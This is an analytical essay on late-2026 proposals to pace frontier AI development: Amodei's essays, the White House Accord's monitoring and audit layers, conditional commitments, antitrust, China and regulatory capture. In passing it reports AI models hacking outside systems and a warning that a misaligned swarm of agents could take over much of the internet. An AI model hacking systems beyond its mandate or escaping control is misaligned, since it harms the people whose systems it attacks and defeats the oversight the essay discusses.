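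The signatories included company leaders such as Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so this was not a revolt of staff against management like the one over Project Maven. OpenAI also endorsed the aim in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said it expected that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Three years earlier, the pause letter had quoted the same phrase, "at some point", from another OpenAI statement.

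In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

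Days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. Hassabis also backed the call, and Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right."

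On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the title does not refer to the superhuman systems that campaigners want to prohibit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check this independently. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems.

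Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

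In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a five-part law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from building its successors entirely on its own, and would pace frontier development more generally. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

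On 3 December the White House set the Accord's first deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

| Text | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, 28 July | American government help with tools to slow AI | nothing |
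| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | slower progress, in three steps | nothing legally; Anthropic promised to admit evaluators |
| White House Accord, 29 September | monitoring, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | nothing legally |
| Amodei's second essay, November | a law with five parts | nothing unless Congress acts |
| White House dates, 3 December | safety teams and auditors within four weeks, standards within nine | nothing legally, but outsiders can see who is late |

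A company could ignore every text in the table without breaking a law. It could also carry out the entire Accord without slowing down, because the Accord adopted the part of Amodei's plan that lets outsiders see what a company does but left out the part that limits the pace of development. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but it commits nobody to doing so.

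### How pacing differs from a pause

A pause stops some kind of AI development for everyone until a set date or until a condition is met. Under Amodei's definition of pacing, companies continue training models and making technical progress, which he wrote "will still seem fast," but they take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

Amodei thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to prevent misbehaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce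 the danger.

That argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for institutions. Governments could have spent six months in 2023 working out how to track chips or inspect data centres, neither of which depended on how capable the models were. If they had, some of the tools the July letter requested might now exist.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations traces this attitude to a "collective fatalism" in the industry, whose members assume that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so the most anyone can do is slow it down.

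Anthropic's June request for a pause mechanism is consistent with its chief executive's opposition to a pause only if the mechanism is for emergencies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls creating such a mechanism "building the brakes". Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. His idea closely resembles Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. The July letter asked only for this kind of mechanism, and over a thousand people whose salaries depend on AI development signed it.

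Pacing is easier to accept than a pause but harder to run. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which requires someone to examine the safety work and approve the next step. A halt needs inspectors who can tell whether a large training run is under way. A paced system also needs people who can judge whether a model is safe enough to build on, and Carlsmith doubts that an international body could do this without countries sharing algorithms and other secrets. If those judgements are poor, pacing adds paperwork but otherwise leaves development unchanged.

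The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is the most concrete part of Amodei's plan. If a developer needs 120 days to produce each much stronger model, it produces about three a year. Adding the wait would stretch the cycle to between 180 and 210 days, reducing output to about two a year or slightly fewer. If AI took over the research and shortened the cycle to 30 days, the developer could produce twelve models a year without the wait, or three to four with it.

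The rule would therefore have only a moderate effect at roughly today's pace, but a drastic one if AI began improving itself very rapidly. Even if research took no time, a developer could manage only four to six steps a year. However, the rule's effect depends on what counts as "much stronger". A developer that improved its model in small increments, each just below the threshold, might never have to wait.

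### Promising to slow if rivals do

A company that slows down alone loses customers, researchers and influence while its rivals carry on. If they all slow down together, each roughly keeps its place. A company can therefore honestly refuse to slow down alone but offer to do so if its rivals do too, and a conditional commitment lets it make that offer publicly. Anthropic's revised safety framework already contained two such promises, and the September statements brought in competitors.

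Whether such promises can hold depends on what each company would gain by cheating. Martin thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, disagree in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), comparing the race to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted by a passing hare. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter chases the hare only when he no longer trusts the others to stay.

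The two-developer game from the start of this account can represent both views. Racing alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint was worth 4, so each developer wanted to cheat even if it fully trusted its rival. Suppose executives come to believe that whoever wins an uncontrolled race may be ruined along with everyone else, which lowers the value of racing alone to 3. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint, even if nobody disapproves of racing. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A developer will therefore restrain itself if it believes p is at least two-thirds.

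So a change in what executives believe about the danger can partly replace the disapproval in the original game. If Landemore and Tang are right, good evidence of what rivals are doing would be enough, without punishing cheats. Evidence alone would fail if Martin is right, because a company that knew its rival had slowed would have more reason to speed up. Public statements cannot show which view is correct, since an executive who planned to cheat would also describe the danger as shared.

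Conditional promises can also be kept without anyone slowing down. If OpenAI promises to slow down when Anthropic does, and Anthropic promises the same about OpenAI, both can keep racing indefinitely. This is Granovetter's problem of ten governments that each wait for one other to join. Somebody has to set a date or go first. Amodei went first on letting in outside evaluators, which was easier than going first on slowing down because giving a METR team access does not make Anthropic's models weaker.

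The evaluators still matter because other companies can't tell from release dates alone whether a developer is keeping a pacing promise. A developer could delay its public models while improving the ones it uses internally, which are the models that would speed up its research. Checking the promise requires knowing how much computing power goes into training, how much AI systems contribute to designing their successors, and when staff start working with a new model.

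The sooner outsiders notice a breach, the less a developer gains from it. Suppose two developers agree to halve their pace and one secretly doesn't. If the other finds out after six months, the cheat has gained three months of progress. If an evaluator reports the breach within two weeks, the gain is about a week, which is hardly worth a scandal. The gain would be larger if the cheat's better models were accelerating its research, so fast detection becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research.

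Landemore and Tang approve of embedded evaluators but doubt that evaluators alone can reassure a rival, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. A rival government would trust them even less. Landemore and Tang think the race also needs a witness whom every party finds credible, and they propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

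The proposal addresses a real weakness, since the accord is between a president and six companies and gives no place to the people who would live with the consequences. An assembly could say with some authority how much risk the public will accept for faster cures. It is less clear how the assembly could serve as a witness, since randomly chosen citizens cannot read training logs and would depend on the same few technical evaluators. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to follow its recommendations.

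### Competition law and the stock market

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to release better models more slowly could look much like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

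The antitrust problem affects only part of the plan. Each company can hire evaluators on its own, and shared testing methods are much less suspicious than shared release dates. Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is right about evaluators, but a careful company lawyer would probably want an exemption before the company agreed to a joint speed limit.

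The Accord has the companies meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but it created no new law, so it does not give them legal permission to coordinate. Even if the administration promised not to prosecute, it could not stop a state attorney general or a private customer from suing. A statute that required every developer to wait 60 days would remove this risk, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

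Investors also make the promise harder to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Martin regards the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Investment in AI could reach 2.5% of America's GDP in 2027, so a real slowdown would alarm people far beyond the two companies.

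Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This is some evidence that he was sincere, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic went ahead with its offering. Basu reported that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

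A public listing might make a pacing promise slightly more credible, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus but not over an essay. For the same reason, company lawyers will want the promise to be vague. A conditional promise should worry investors less than an unconditional one, because it takes effect only when competitors give up the same revenue.

Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, would like to change how success in AI is judged. He told the Associated Press that people judge airlines by whether they are on time and how long they have gone without a crash, but tolerate significant failures in AI. Customers and investors have not yet adopted the airline standard for AI, but if they did, a cautious company would benefit from its caution even if its rivals didn't promise to be cautious too.

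### China and the limits of a national slowdown

American opponents of pacing most often argue that China would not slow down. Landemore and Tang describe the race between companies as part of a larger race between countries, and say the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules is "If we slow down, China wins."

Amodei shares the fear and opposes any slowdown that would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while Washington looks for an agreement. He suggested three levels of agreement, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He argued that going from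 "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

If the United States slows down alone, it can gain no more time than its lead over China. Suppose American companies would reach some critical level of capability in one year and China would reach it six months later. If the American companies halved their pace, they would take two years, and China would get there six months before them. The extra "year or two" that Amodei wants therefore requires China to slow down as well, or an American lead of at least that length. This explains why he combines pacing with chip controls. The objection about China is correct for a long unilateral slowdown, but much weaker against a delay of two or three months.

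Beijing has its own reasons for caution about Amodei's plan. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side with its deterrent. Those treaties suited two powers with roughly equal arsenals. A speed limit preserves whatever gap exists when it starts, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that accepting the plan would mean staying second. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason.

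China has so far responded with talks, including the dialogue and incident hotline agreed during Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. Amodei applauded the hotline in his November essay, but China has not publicly offered to slow its developers. Little more than a week after the visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused to go further, so the American government was also unwilling to take the third of Amodei's steps.

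Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted a deal. Carlsmith considers computing power the best point of leverage, because frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Like Barnett, he expects better algorithms to weaken controls on chips over time. He also worries that international control could concentrate power in a few hands, and that a badly run attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He still concludes that countries should try hard to be able to restrain AI, because some plan is better than none if survival turns out to require restraint.

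### Why the executives changed their minds

Several things happened in the same few months, and each offers an explanation for the change.

The timing of the calls is consistent with security incidents having prompted them. Employees published their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Accord's wording on unintended hacking also followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism in June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the incidents cannot be the only cause.

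Amodei's other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's June warning supports this claim. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, though Hassabis had backed the September call. He was either responding to something besides his own laboratory's figures or acting on what he expected to happen later.

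Employees added pressure. Coxon resigned days before Amodei published, and Amodei has described using recruitment to influence competitors. When new staff chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. The method would work equally well against Anthropic if researchers started leaving it over safety. Staff concern was not enough by itself, however. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

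Public alarm is the weakest explanation of the timing, because polls had found majorities in favor of slowing AI since 2023 and executives had ignored them for three years. Martin argues more convincingly for a gradual build-up, as more scientists gave warnings and more people saw for themselves what AI could do. He also cites an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get Claude's help with research relevant to biological weapons.

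Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A limit that preserves each company's position benefits the leader. This does not explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since their companies were behind, although a follower can also benefit if the leader's slowdown gives it time to catch up.

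Some evidence could separate these explanations. If incidents were the main cause, executives should lose interest in a slowdown after a quiet year and spend more on containing agents than on delaying them. If faster research was the cause, the companies whose AI does the most research should accept the tightest limits. If staff pressure was the cause, concessions should follow resignations and go furthest where researchers are hardest to replace. The best test of commercial interest is whether Anthropic would still support a speed limit after falling behind, or would accept a cap on capability instead. Unlike a speed limit, a cap would let competitors catch up. Internal emails would help test all of these explanations, and a court case might make some emails public.

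The evidence so far suggests that the executives spoke when they did mostly because of the incidents and the faster research. Commercial interest better explains what they then agreed to, because the Accord left out the only measure that would have reduced anyone's revenue.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has gained so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The accusation against pacing is that a leading company wants audits, licences and waiting periods because it can afford them and a newcomer cannot.

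Anthropic's position on open models gives the accusation some support. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are among the cheapest competitors to Claude. In July other technology companies published a letter defending open models, which Anthropic did not sign, according to Willison. Amodei instead warned about misuse and authoritarian governments and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. He also said Anthropic had never advocated banning open models.

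The content of the November plan does not fit the charge as well. The plan would let the government block training it considered too risky, and the companies closest to the frontier would face that power first. Like the revenue threshold in the state laws, it would spare almost all start-ups, since very few can train a model near the frontier. The danger would grow if Congress set the threshold low or left the technical details to a committee drawn from the companies.

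Sacks's approval of the Accord also seems inconsistent with his objection. If his concern is the industry's influence over the rules, the Accord allows more of it than a statute would, because companies hire their own auditors and meet to write their own standards. Karpf criticizes the calls for pacing on similar grounds, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and concludes that people should take Amodei's essay seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

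### Leaving the companies, or suing them

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice challenges the researchers who signed the July letter and stayed in their jobs. It also challenges the idea behind Anthropic, that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others towards safety.

Resigning and staying give a worried researcher different kinds of influence. Coxon's resignation drew more attention than most internal memos will, but a researcher can resign from a company only once, and then no longer knows what happens inside it. If most of the worried staff left, the people who remained would be less likely to object to a reckless project or to tell an evaluator about it. But a researcher who stays contributes skilled work to the race and makes the company look more respectable.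 Bengio's advice is stronger for people whose work mainly makes models more capable than for those who test them.

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

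A court order would bind five rivals at once without requiring them to trust one another, which no promise has done. But it would not bind developers in China, and one judge would have to settle a question that Congress has avoided. Even if the case fails, it could make executives less candid. Amodei's essays and Anthropic's prospectus are now potential evidence against the company, and a lawyer might reasonably advise other chief executives not to voice similar concerns. That would be a loss, since frank warnings from the people who build AI have done a good deal to make restraint respectable.

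### Whether anyone has slowed down

By early December there was no public evidence that any company had slowed down. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5.2 models appeared the same autumn. Companies may still have slowed down, because they might have trained the released models before September or be holding back stronger ones. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he does not say how much its research has slowed.

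Google DeepMind has come closest to publishing a measurement. In October it reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, which rules out a large acceleration but does not amount to pacing. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, an executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Without an agreed measure, a company can say it is pacing itself and nobody can contradict it. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could supply one, for example by recording how long each company waits between finishing a model and using it to build the next. But both companies can require redactions, so the figure might not become public.

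The dates the White House announced on 3 December will provide simpler evidence. After 31 December, journalists can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. A company that has hired one will have kept its promise, even if in December it trained its next model faster than the last.
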